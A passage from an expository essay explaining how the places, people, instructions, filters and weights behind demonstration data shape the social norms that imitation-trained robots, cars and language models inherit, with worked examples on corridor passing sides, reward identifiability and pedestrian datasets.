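# How the choice of demonstration environment shapes the norms of imitation-trained agents

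## Demonstration environments and how agents learn from them

Imitation learning trains a robot, a vehicle or a language model to reproduce recorded behaviour instead of maximising a stated reward. Engineers favour it where good conduct is easier to show than to define, and moving through a crowd is a standard case. For *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) steered two robots by joystick around the campus of the University of Texas at Austin and published 8.7 hours of recordings for others to train on. They warned that the recordings might carry regional habits, such as staying to the right and overtaking on the left. Suppose a builder trains a robot on them and deploys it in Singapore, where people prefer the left side of a walkway, according to *ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026). When the robot meets someone head-on in a corridor,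 it moves to its right and the other person moves to their left, so both end up on the same side of the corridor, face to face.

That robot's training objective doesn't specify a side. The builder determined the side, perhaps without noticing, by choosing where the recordings came from. A norm here is a regularity in behaviour that people in a place expect of one another, whether or not it is written down. An agent's demonstration environment is the set of places, people, times, instructions and filters that determine which behaviour ends up in its training data.

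### Predicting what a person did

The demonstrator is the person whose behaviour enters the recording: a driver, a robot's remote operator, a writer. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, say "teacher" and avoid the usual word "expert", because a teacher need not have expert knowledge. Each demonstration is a pair, a situation *s* and the action *a* that the demonstrator took in it. A policy π is a rule that maps situations to actions, with adjustable parameters θ. Training looks for the parameters under which the policy's output strays least from the recorded actions, summed over the whole set of recorded pairs D:

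$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \ell\big(a, \pi_\theta(s)\big)$$

The loss ℓ measures the gap between what the demonstrator did and what the policy would do. Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains the policy only to reduce this loss. It dates back at least to 1988, when ALVINN, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University, learned to turn images into driving actions. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) count ALVINN among the field's first successes.

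Karnan and colleagues cloned their own operators' driving in this way. Their network predicted the operator's next path and joystick commands from two seconds of laser scans and motion data, plus a route from a conventional planner. Fourteen people who then met the robot indoors rated how considerate it was of them at 4.39 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.86 for the conventional planner alone. So the method can pass on manners that nobody programmed, which is why people use it.

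Imitation training passes on local customs the same way it passes on skills. If operators went right in 95 of 100 recorded corridor encounters, a policy that outputs probabilities and is trained to maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions fits best when it goes right 95 percent of the time. The loss does not distinguish the part of the manoeuvre that avoids a collision from the part that follows local habit. Mixing recordings from different places does not necessarily help. If half the operators swerved half a metre left and half swerved half a metre right, and the network cannot tell the places apart, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, which is straight ahead into the pedestrian.

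Inverse reinforcement learning first infers the reward that a demonstrator seems to pursue and then trains an agent to maximise it. Osa and colleagues cite a four-legged robot whose footstep planning carried over to new terrain because its builders had recovered such a reward. The inferred reward still depends on where the demonstrations were recorded, though, and the recordings may fit more than one reward.

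Language models learn by behaviour cloning too. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, spell out the correspondence. The situation is the prompt *x* together with the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the only consequence of an action is that the token joins the text. Training then maximises

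$$\sum_{i}\sum_{h} \log \pi\big(a^i_h \mid x^i, a^i_{1:h-1}\big)$$

over documents *i* and positions *h*. This is the cloning objective with a logarithmic loss, and the demonstrators are whoever wrote the documents. The text on which a model first learns to predict the next word is its pretraining corpus. Post-training, the later training that turns the pretrained model into an assistant, may bring in explicit rewards, but part of it is imitation as well. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), researchers took pairs of a good and a bad response and applied the ordinary next-word loss to the good one. The judgement of what was good lay entirely in the choice of text.

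### The decisions behind a recording

Osa and colleagues list questions that anyone building an imitation-learning system has to answer, including who should demonstrate, how to record the demonstrations, and which recorded motions to leave out. Six decisions matter most for tracing norms: where the demonstrations take place, when they take place, who gives them, what instructions the demonstrators receive, which demonstrations are discarded, and how the rest are weighted.

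Demonstration environments differ most obviously in place. Marpally and colleagues deliberately went beyond Austin to eight sites in five countries, though seven are university campuses and the other is a science museum. For cars, Yaak's *LeRobot goes to driving school* presents Learning to Drive (L2D), a dataset from 60 driving-school cars in 30 German cities. For text, the place is the venue where people published it. Roughly 80 percent of the 450 billion tokens used to train *OPEN-1B* (2026), a language model with a fully documented training run, came from the web.

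Demonstrations can come from a period as short as an afternoon. Karnan and colleagues drove their robots at peak hours and, on two game days, near the university's football stadium, so their recordings include far more crowds than recordings from a night shift would. Yaak's fleet recorded over three years. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter language model trained only on text from before 1931. A cutoff date limits how recent a model's norms can be, but it doesn't determine which earlier period they typically come from. For example, resobscura notes in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that talkie will name Herbert Hoover as the current American president in one answer and James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, in another.

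Who demonstrates matters even within one place. Four people drove the Austin robots, including two who wrote the paper. From ten seconds of driving on the same road, a classifier could tell two of the four apart 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The test was small (sixteen drives, four of them held out), but it suggests that a dataset with few demonstrators records personal style along with local custom. Yaak recorded both driving instructors and learners, and counts the instructors' driving as free of mistakes. Talkie's demonstrators are people whose writing was printed. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* lists Talkie's sources as books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law.

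Instructions shape what demonstrators do during recording. Marpally and colleagues told remote operators to choose a goal before setting off and to speak through the robot only in three stock phrases, such as "Excuse Me". The operators also had to stay as far from the robot as they safely could, so that passers-by would think it was autonomous. Yaak classifies its drives by the official German catalogue of driving tasks and gives every drive the same overall task, which is to follow the waypoints and the traffic rules. With text, the instructions may be added after the writing is done. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the model's makers built its chat version from pairs of instructions and responses extracted from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias.

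The recording set-up can also produce differences that look cultural. In ACME, the robots spoke much less often at the two Japanese sites than at the sites in Singapore and Spain. Marpally and colleagues attribute this to the equipment. In Japan, the operators walked along holding a suitcase-shaped robot, and pedestrians reacted to the person. In Singapore and Spain, the operators steered from a distance, had less control, and used the speaker more. An agent that imitates these recordings would still speak less in Japan, even if the equipment caused the difference.

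Developers then discard some of the collected material. ACME's operators pressed "Discard" when, for example, a pedestrian came over to talk to them, and the team removed recordings with no pedestrians in them. In KrASIA's *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla*, Lang Xianpeng, who leads driving research at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, said the company's teams had subjectively evaluated what makes a good driver. Drivers who often braked or accelerated sharply didn't meet the standard, even if they were skilled. Only 3 percent of 800,000 owners qualified, about 24,000 people. Text datasets are narrowed with quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that determine which documents to keep. The pipeline behind *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a small language model, kept about 3.0 million of 9.7 million candidate records.

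Weighting is the least visible decision, and builders often make it by default. ACME holds 15.4 hours of robot recordings from Singapore and Japan and 13.9 from the United States, Spain and Germany, so a builder who treats every hour alike gives a slight majority to countries where people keep left. The driving planners in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) learned from simulated routes with extra copies of the rare scenarios, so they met unusual situations more often than an ordinary driver does. OPEN-1B's builders weighted each source by its size on disk and relied on filters that other teams had already applied. *Olmo 3* (2025) intervened more, raising the share of web text on science and technology, and found that repeating the top 5 percent by quality score gave better results. *K2-V2* (2025) treated the number of duplicates of a document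 as a sign of its quality and gave documents with more than a thousand duplicates ten times the basic weight, so the model trained more often on text that other people had copied widely.

### Missing skills and inherited norms

A self-driving car trained in another country may lack the skill to handle a roundabout because its training data included too few of them. It may also drive the roundabout smoothly but follow norms inherited from its training, accepting gaps and giving way as drivers do in the country where it learned.

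Engineers are familiar with missing skills and usually fix them by adding more data of the right kind. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a policy trained on about seven minutes of manual driving in a simulator could follow the road, but around one run in ten ended in a collision, and the failures clustered where there was little data. Recordings from the simulator's autopilot contained too few turns because it picked its direction at random at junctions. The author fixed this by listing the feasible manoeuvres from each starting point and recording them systematically.

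More data from the same environment does not remove an inherited norm and probably entrenches it. The etiquette advice of the language model Talkie is an example of such a norm. In a sample printed in Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), the model answered that a gentleman calling on a lady should come between two and six on weekday afternoons, send up his card, and call no more than once a fortnight in winter. The answer is fluent and specific, and a reader of the old manuals might find little to correct. (The chat version was trained directly on such manuals, so the answer may owe more to them than to the pretraining corpus.) By contrast, the same model's doubt that there will be a second world war simply reflects missing information.

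A rough test for telling a missing skill from an inherited norm is to ask whether the demonstrators would call the behaviour a mistake. If they would, the agent lacks a skill; if they wouldn't but the people around the agent would, it has inherited a norm. Ordinary evaluation overlooks inherited norms because held-out recordings come from the same environment, so an agent that copies local custom perfectly gets a perfect score. The test doesn't settle every case. For example, the CARLA project's later recordings ran at a fixed target speed of 18 miles per hour with lane changes disabled, and a driver stuck behind a car trained on them could not tell whether it was incapable or extremely cautious.

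Missing skills and inherited norms both cause problems under distribution shift, when the situations an agent meets in use differ from those it trained on. Carmakers limit that shift by restricting a car to an operational design domain, the road types, places and conditions they designed it for. If a car never learned to handle roundabouts, the restriction can keep it away from them. But the restriction prevents problems with inherited norms only if the permitted places have the same driving customs as the places where the demonstrations were recorded.

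Sometimes the recordings don't determine which norm the agent has learned. In Austin, "keep right" and "keep to the side that people here keep to" usually call for the same move, but in Singapore they call for opposite moves. A conflict case is a situation like this, in which two norms both fit the training data but call for different actions. Something other than the recorded choices has to determine which norm the agent follows.

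### When a regularity becomes a choice

When a robot acts on the description "people on this campus keep right," it turns the description into a rule, and the people in its way have to adjust. In Singapore those people had no part in choosing the rule, and even the builder may not know that there was a choice. Li Auto's standard also affects people who did not choose it. A preference for gentle braking is easy to defend, but the company's staff set the standard, a small minority of owners supplied the examples, and everyone who shares the road with the cars lives with the result.

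A robot has to pass on one side or the other, so an engineer who wrote the rule by hand would also be imposing a choice. But others can read and dispute a written rule, while a rule learned from recordings goes unnoticed until someone looks for it or the robot gets in someone's way. A copied habit carries a value only where other people have expectations about the behaviour. If operators happened to steer around a puddle, for example, nobody would mind a robot swerving at the same spot.

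It isn't obvious how far the demonstration environment, rather than an explicit objective, determines what an agent treats as proper conduct, because few working systems learn only by imitation. Li Auto adds hand-written fallback rules against extreme steering, and talkie's chat version went through a round of training in which another language model judged its answers. But explicit guidance also has limits. When Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) showed a present-day language model examples of period prose and asked for more like it, the output did not match the period's style. Further training on old texts fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell the difference. They tentatively concluded that a model may have to learn from period prose in pretraining. Their evidence concerns style and historical perspective, so whether conduct is equally hard to change needs separate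 tests.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish what anyone could infer from a given set of recordings under stated assumptions. Its central concept is identifiability, which is whether an unlimited amount of the data would be enough to single out one explanation. A proof about identifiability covers every algorithm that meets the assumptions, but it does not show whether a real campus or corpus meets them.

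Measuring a dataset shows which patterns an agent could copy and who produced them, but it cannot show that an agent copied them or that a particular filter made the difference. The report on L20-Edu-135M counts what the filters removed but does not attribute any gain to a single filter, because nobody trained a matched model without the filters.

Establishing cause and effect requires controlled experiments that change the training data and hold everything else fixed. Talkie's makers also released a counterpart trained on modern text, with the same architecture and amount of training computation. If the two base models answer differently, the text is very likely the cause, but old and modern text differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

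Transfer tests evaluate a trained agent in a new place. In zero-shot transfer, the agent gets no training data from that place. The most informative transfer tests are closed-loop, meaning the agent's actions determine what it encounters next. For example, a robot on the wrong side of a corridor has to deal with the person it has blocked. A drop in performance is still ambiguous, because unfamiliar buildings and camera angles can cause it as easily as unfamiliar social norms can.

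Observing deployed systems comes closest to what people experience, and it reveals behavior that researchers did not think to test in the laboratory. It is also the weakest method for identifying causes, because recordings, rewards and hand-written rules have all shaped a car or chatbot by the time it reaches the public, and outsiders rarely know how much each contributed.

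## What demonstrations from one environment can and cannot reveal

### Situations nobody recorded

Behaviour cloning fits a policy to its demonstrators only in the situations they got into. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the cloning objective as the share of recorded steps at which the policy disagrees with the demonstrator. As recordings accumulate, this share approaches

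$$L(\pi) = \sum_{s} d(s)\,\Pr[\pi(s) \neq a \mid s]$$

where *d(s)* is the share of their time that the demonstrators spend in situation *s*. If they never enter a situation, its term is zero whatever the policy does there. Two policies that agree wherever the demonstrators went and differ everywhere else have the same loss, and no quantity of further recordings from the same place will separate them.

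In situations the demonstrations don't cover, the agent's behaviour depends on the network's architecture, its starting values, the training procedure and any assumptions the builder adds. Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) had to add assumptions in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* because their 15 demonstrations of a simulated robot meeting a person at a narrow crossing left many positions unvisited. They generated extra paths from six random starting points near each original start and added a term to the training loss that gives neighbouring points on the floor similar values. Both steps are sensible, but they encode the designers' guess about what a considerate robot would do half a metre from any demonstrated path.

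An agent's own mistakes can also take it into unrecorded situations, because once it is in use, its actions determine what comes next, rather than the demonstrator's. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can compound as a result, with worst-case total error growing with the square of the task's length. Suppose an agent errs at one step in a thousand in familiar situations and never recovers after its first error. On average, it spends about 5 steps in error over a 100-step task and about 19 over a 200-step task. If it always recovered immediately, those averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

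In Foster and colleagues' notation, if a task takes *H* steps and training produces the policy π̂, the agent's expected shortfall against the demonstrator is at most a constant times

$$R \cdot H \cdot L(\hat{\pi})$$

where *R* is the range of the total reward. If each step can earn up to one unit, *R* equals *H*, which gives the square. Ross and Bagnell's example of a task that reaches this limit has only three states.

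The usual remedy for compounding errors is to let the agent act and ask the demonstrator what they would have done in the situations it reaches. Foster and colleagues found that this is often unnecessary. Cloning with a logarithmic loss has an error bound that grows only in proportion to the task's length if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, the network uses the same parameters at every step, and the network can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. If demonstrators vary their actions, as any mixed group of people does, growth with the square of the task's length is unavoidable in the worst case.

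Even the better bound does little to show that an agent follows good norms. It compares the agent with the demonstrator, who may behave badly, so a car that perfectly copies a careless driver has no shortfall. The bound also applies only in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded, so it does not cover the Austin robot's use in Singapore. Corrections from the Austin operators would improve the robot's recovery from mistakes, but they would also reflect the operators' own habits.

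### Two rules for one corridor

Recordings can cover a situation thoroughly and still fit two different rules for handling it. Suppose a builder records 100 head-on encounters in a corridor where 95 percent of people keep right, and the robot's operator always takes whichever side the other person leaves free. When the other person keeps right, the free side is the operator's right. So in 95 encounters the operator goes right, which fits both "keep right" and "take the side the other person leaves free". The two rules conflict only in the other 5, where the person walks on their left and the operator goes left to avoid them.

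Only those 5 encounters provide evidence about which rule the operator was following. A network that ignores the other person and goes right 95 percent of the time has an average logarithmic loss of about 0.20 per encounter, while a network that responds to the other person's position can reduce it to zero. A recording of only 20 encounters has a 36 percent chance of containing no conflict cases.

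Filtering the data can also remove the evidence. The operator probably braked or swerved late in the 5 unusual encounters, so a standard that penalises abrupt manoeuvres, like the one Li Auto applies to its drivers, would tend to discard them. A developer might also drop them as anomalies. Both rules would then fit every remaining encounter. A network would probably learn "keep right", which is the simpler function because it needs no information about the other person.

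If the builder then deploys the robot where 90 percent of people keep left, the choice of rule matters a great deal:

| Encounters | "Keep right" goes wrong | "Take the free side" goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 recorded, 95 people keep right | 5 | 0 |
| 95 left after the filter | 0 | 0 |
| 100 in the new place, 90 people keep left | 90 | 0 |

Adding 100 recordings from the new place would rule out "keep right", which now fails in 95 of 200 encounters. But if the network can recognise the two buildings, a third rule fits fairly well: go right in one building and left in the other. That rule fails in only 15 of 200 encounters, namely the 5 and the 10 in which somebody went against local custom, and it gives no guidance in a third building. So variety in the data helps, but the encounters that distinguish courtesy from habit are still the ones that look like noise. (They are also good material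 for tests.)

### Mistaking a correlate for a cause

In the example, the operator goes right because the other person has left that side free. A recording shows both events but not whether either caused the other. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained with the dashboard in view can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. It has low loss on recorded driving, but on the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. A network trained on the same video with the dashboard masked out attends to the pedestrian and drives well.

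An agent with more information can perform worse. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, in which one policy also received the car's recent path. It predicted held-out human driving better than the policy without that history (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied widely, so the exact ratio is unreliable. De Haan and colleagues found a similar effect in their own tests on simple control tasks and Atari games when they added the demonstrator's previous action to the input. Policies with this input fitted the held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but they needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without it, or failed altogether.

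These tests planted the misleading cue on purpose. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) makes that criticism. It also argues that one such cue is widespread without being planted, because people mostly continue what they are doing, so an agent that sees its recent history learns to repeat its last action.

Recordings alone generally cannot show what caused what, so the remedies involve intervening. De Haan and colleagues treat each observed feature as a possible cause, which gives 2ⁿ candidate explanations for *n* features, and train one network that can act on any of them. They then narrow the candidates by asking the demonstrator what to do in situations where the candidates predict different actions, or by running the candidates and comparing their scores. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded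 Imitation Learning*, avoid both questions and scores by varying the starting state of a demonstration. In the corridor, a builder could ask a colleague to walk on the left and see what the operator does. Comparing scores is less suitable for finding a norm, because someone first has to decide how to score the encounters, which brings back the explicit objective that imitation was supposed to replace.

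The brake-light error and the "keep right" error have the same structure, but the brake-light error is easier to detect. The car with the brake-light error fails as soon as it drives itself, even on the streets where its builders recorded the data. A robot that keeps right for the wrong reason passes 95 percent of people smoothly in its home corridor, so a closed-loop test there would show little wrong.

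### How much one full stop should count

Even when recordings show clearly what people did, different people may have done different things. Osa and colleagues note that many imitation methods implicitly assume a single expert, and that with several experts a builder has to decide whom to imitate or how to combine them. Suppose that 0.5 percent of the drivers in a dataset come to a full stop at a stop sign and the rest roll through slowly. (The figure comes from a real case covered in the discussion of deployed cars.) A network that cannot distinguish the two groups from what it observes will stop fully 0.5 percent of the time if it samples its actions from the probabilities it has learned, and never if it always takes the most likely action.

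A builder who wants more full stops can count each one as *w* recordings. If the original share is *p* and the desired share is *q*, the weight has to satisfy

$$\frac{wp}{wp + (1-p)} = q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{q\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-q)}$$

For *p* = 0.005 and *q* = 0.95, the weight is about 3,780. The weight is 199 for a target of 50 percent and about 19,700 for a target of 99 percent. A car that always takes the most likely action switches from never stopping fully to always stopping fully when the weight rises past 199.

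The recordings show how often people stopped, but not which of these weights to use. The target *q* has to come from somewhere else, such as traffic law, a safety analysis or the builder's view of good driving. A weight of one is also a choice, because it adopts the prevailing habit as the standard. Deleting every rolling stop amounts to an infinite weight. A builder may have good reason to do that, since the law requires a full stop, but it puts the law ahead of what drivers behind the car may expect.

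Large weights also make a policy depend on very few people. Of 10,000 recorded approaches to a stop sign, 50 would end in a full stop, and a weight of 3,780 would give those 50 approaches 95 percent of the total weight. Suppose most of those drivers stopped because another car was crossing. The network could fit the reweighted data by stopping for crossing traffic and rolling through empty junctions, which is not the rule the builder meant the weight to produce.

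### Inferring the reward behind the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning might seem to avoid all this, since a robot that had learned "don't get in anyone's way" could adapt to each place. But the same ambiguity returns one level up. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards under which an observed policy is optimal and found that there is usually a large set of them. Write *R* for the list of rewards, one per situation, γ for the factor by which the demonstrator discounts the future, P_π for the table of probabilities of moving between situations under the observed policy, and P_a for the same table under an alternative action *a*. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

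$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The conditions require that no single departure from the observed behaviour would have done better under the reward. They are linear inequalities, so they typically leave a region of possible rewards. This region always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviours are equally good.

Part of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change how an agent would behave in any environment. They call this representational unidentifiability and distinguish it from experimental unidentifiability, in which two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but different behaviour in others. In their example, an agent in a grid of squares always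 takes a shortest path to square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps square *y* is also worth a little and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. Both explanations fit the observed behaviour, but they predict different behaviour if walls made *x* hard to reach.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured how much a single environment leaves open. They assume a demonstrator who usually takes better actions but sometimes takes worse ones, with a parameter λ for the amount of randomness. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action *a* in situation *s*, and T(s′|s,a) the probability that this leads to situation *s′*. Now pick any function *v* at all as the value of being in each situation. The reward

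$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

makes the observed behaviour optimal. There is one such reward for every choice of *v*. With *n* situations and *k* actions, a reward consists of *nk* numbers, and complete knowledge of the policy fixes only *n*(*k* − 1) of them. If a robot can go only left or right, half the numbers remain open even after unlimited recording.

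In the corridor, operators may value the right-hand side for its own sake, or they may value getting past the other person without a collision. Their behaviour in one place reflects the sum of these two values. Any reward that fits the behaviour is enough to imitate them in the same corridor, but predicting what they would do among left-keeping pedestrians requires knowing how much each value contributes.

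Practical methods rely on assumptions to choose among the candidate rewards. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Kathuria and colleagues use the popular maximum-entropy approach, which assumes that the probability of a demonstration rises exponentially with its reward. According to Cao and colleagues, many methods of this family implicitly assume a short-sighted demonstrator. That would be an odd assumption about a pedestrian, who often picks a side several steps before it matters.

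### What a second environment adds

Amin and Singh proved that a learner who can choose the environments needs very few. Their method first finds the most and least rewarding situations by having the demonstrator choose between pairs. For every other situation, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. The probability at which the demonstrator switches shows how rewarding the situation is. Because the method tests all the situations in parallel and halves the uncertainty each time, the number of environments grows only with log(*d*/ε), for *d* situations and a precision of ε. For 100 situations and a precision of 0.01, it needs about twenty environments.

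To recover the reward from demonstrations, the learner must see what the demonstrator would do in every situation and be free to decide how actions lead from one situation to another, and the demonstrator must act optimally in every environment. Even then, the learner recovers the reward only up to scale and a constant, and only if some situations are worth more than others. Amin and Singh call such a learner omnipotent and consider it unrealistic. For a learner who can only choose from a fixed set of environments, they prove that greedily picking the most informative one each time comes close to the best possible plan, given somewhat more attempts. They tested this on a grid of 100 squares with true rewards of 10, 1 and 0, where the learner could only build walls. The best result from any single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square, which is too inaccurate to reliably distinguish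 a reward of 10 from a reward of 1.

Cao and colleagues need only two environments, under different conditions. The demonstrators must have the same reward in both, and the learner must know their complete policies, their discount factors, the amount of randomness and the effects of every action. The two environments must also be "value-distinguishing". Using a tilde for the second environment, this means that the equation

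$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde{w}(s) - \tilde{\gamma} \sum_{s'} \tilde{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde{w}(s')$$

can hold for all situations and actions only if *w* or *w̃* is the same everywhere. Roughly, no error about the value of future situations could go unnoticed in both places. The two policies then determine the reward up to a constant, or else no single reward fits both. If the environments barely differ, the condition may hold on paper, but small errors in estimating the policies produce large errors in the reward. Two similar campuses are therefore a poor pair.

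For social norms, the hardest condition to meet is that the demonstrators share the same reward. Other people's walking habits are part of the environment, because they affect what happens when the robot goes left or right. If the Austin operators went to Singapore and began passing on the left, that would be good evidence that they care about staying out of people's way. Recordings by Singaporean operators in Singapore would be weaker evidence, because the place and the demonstrators would both have changed. People in both places might want to avoid blocking others, or each group might simply value passing on its usual side, the right in Texas and the left in Singapore. If no single reward fits both sets of recordings, that at least shows that the demonstrators want different things or that the model of their behaviour is wrong.

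Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most earlier studies used one fixed environment, and that even those with several aimed to reproduce behaviour in the environments at hand. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose each new demonstration environment for what it will reveal. They start from a belief P over possible rewards and look for the environment *T* in which even the best policy under that belief would lose most:

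$$\max_{T} \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim P}\big[V^{*}_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big]$$

Here V* is the highest total reward that someone who knew *R* could expect, and V^π is the total reward expected from the policy π. Suppose a learner were unsure whether an operator values being on the right-hand side or having an unobstructed path. The method would select a corridor where people keep left for demonstrations, because no policy would do well there under both rewards, whereas one policy would in a corridor where people keep right.

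Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the idea in a maze with three goals and patches of lava. A demonstrator who starts in the same maze every time walks to the nearest goal, so the learner never finds out about the other two. Random obstacles didn't reliably help, and some made the maze unsolvable. When their method designed the mazes, the learner located all three goals after three rounds of two demonstrations each.

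They also compared methods in altered environments that the learner had never observed, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 matches the demonstrator. In a continuous maze, deliberately chosen environments gave a score of 71, randomly chosen ones 53, a single environment 52 and behaviour cloning 22, all from 50 demonstrations. Adding more demonstrations in the single environment did not significantly improve the result. But on a simulated running task, random choice did about as well as deliberate choice, and on a swimming task behaviour cloning scored highest, at 130, because changes to gravity and body shape hardly affected the copied movements.

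None of these tasks involves other people, so they show that the choice of environments can matter for inferring a reward, but not how much it matters for norms. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that once the expected loss falls to zero in every environment on the builder's list, the average of the remaining candidate rewards leads to optimal behaviour in all of them. The proof does not cover unlisted environments, so a robot whose builder listed twenty American campuses could meet the condition and still keep right in Singapore, where people keep left.

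### Written rewards have environments too

Arguably, none of this is specific to imitation. An engineer who writes a reward by hand also has a particular environment in mind, and the reward can lead to unintended behaviour elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds a method on this observation. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward covers only those. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward does not penalise, and drives through it.

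Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote down, w* the weights she would endorse on reflection, M̃ the environment she had in mind, and φ(ξ) the features of a path ξ, such as how much grass it crosses. They assume that

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\,]\big)$$

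so Alice probably picked a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environment she was thinking of, and β stands for how good she is at this. In a world without lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour. The robot should therefore consider both possible. If it then plans for the worst of the plausible rewards, it goes around the lava.

In another version of the example, two sensors agree on every kind of terrain in training but disagree on lava, where one of them reports a target. Alice's reward relies on that sensor, but a reward based on the other would have worked equally well in training. This is a conflict case in a hand-written reward. The cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors confirm. A corridor robot could be similarly cautious by slowing down until the other person has picked a side.

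In small grid worlds, this approach reliably kept the robot off the lava when the features identified the terrain directly. It did less well when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot avoiding everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises, and they suggest that it ask the designer instead.

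The objection is largely right. One of their approximations even converts the written reward into imaginary demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave under Alice's reward in her environment, pretends that it has watched β demonstrations of that behaviour, and applies inverse reinforcement learning. On this view, a hand-written reward and a set of recordings are both evidence about what someone wanted in one place, so replacing the recordings with a formula does not remove the dependence on that place.

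If Alice thinks of lava, she can add a penalty for it to a written reward function even if there is none in the training environment. An operator recording demonstrations can show how to avoid lava only where there is some, and how to give way to left-keeping pedestrians only where people walk on the left.

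## Norms measured in recordings of pedestrians and traffic

### Campuses, sidewalks and a museum

Recordings of pedestrians usually come from a single country. Marpally and colleagues list 18 earlier datasets of pedestrian paths alongside ACME, of which 17 cover one country and the other covers two. A single-country dataset can't show which habits are local, because it includes no other country for comparison.

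The Austin dataset, SCAND, has the same limitation. It consists of 138 drives covering 25 miles, and Karnan and colleagues describe the people around the robots as mostly students, faculty and others on campus. They tagged the robot as moving with pedestrian traffic on 74 drives and against it on only 22, although a robot has to choose which side to pass on mainly when it meets oncoming pedestrians.

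*Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues, 2023) presents MuSoHu, a dataset recorded by people instead of robots. Thirteen people wore a helmet fitted with the sensors that robots normally carry and walked about 100 kilometres in 20 hours, on the campus of George Mason University and around Washington, DC. The helmet is easy to copy, and Nguyen and colleagues hoped that groups in other countries would make their own. Builders could then adapt a robot to how close together people walk in a given culture.

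ACME's makers did record abroad. They collected 29.35 hours of robot recordings and 43.5 hours of overhead video, but the amounts vary a great deal by site:

| Site | Robot hours | Overhead hours | Pedestrian tracks | Layouts with enough tracks to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National University of Singapore | 6.54 | 10.01 | 31,848 | open, wide corridor, narrow corridor |
| Miraikan science museum, Japan | 7.53 | 12.39 | 21,322 | open, wide corridor, narrow corridor |
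| Keio University, Japan | 1.35 | 3.84 | 5,095 | open |
| Carnegie Mellon University, US | 1.56 | 2.65 | 1,987 | wide corridor, narrow corridor |
| University of Michigan, US | 3.20 | 5.10 | 3,728 | open, wide corridor |
| George Mason University, US | 3.45 | 2.30 | 3,186 | wide corridor |
| University of Bonn, Germany | 2.43 | 7.27 | 4,892 | open |
| University of Extremadura, Spain | 3.29 | none | none | none |

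Singapore and Japan account for slightly more than half of the robot hours but 81 percent of the pedestrian tracks. Anyone who trains a pedestrian-prediction model on this data, weighting every track equally, is therefore using more than four tracks from left-keeping countries for every one from a right-keeping country.

### Passing side, speed and personal space

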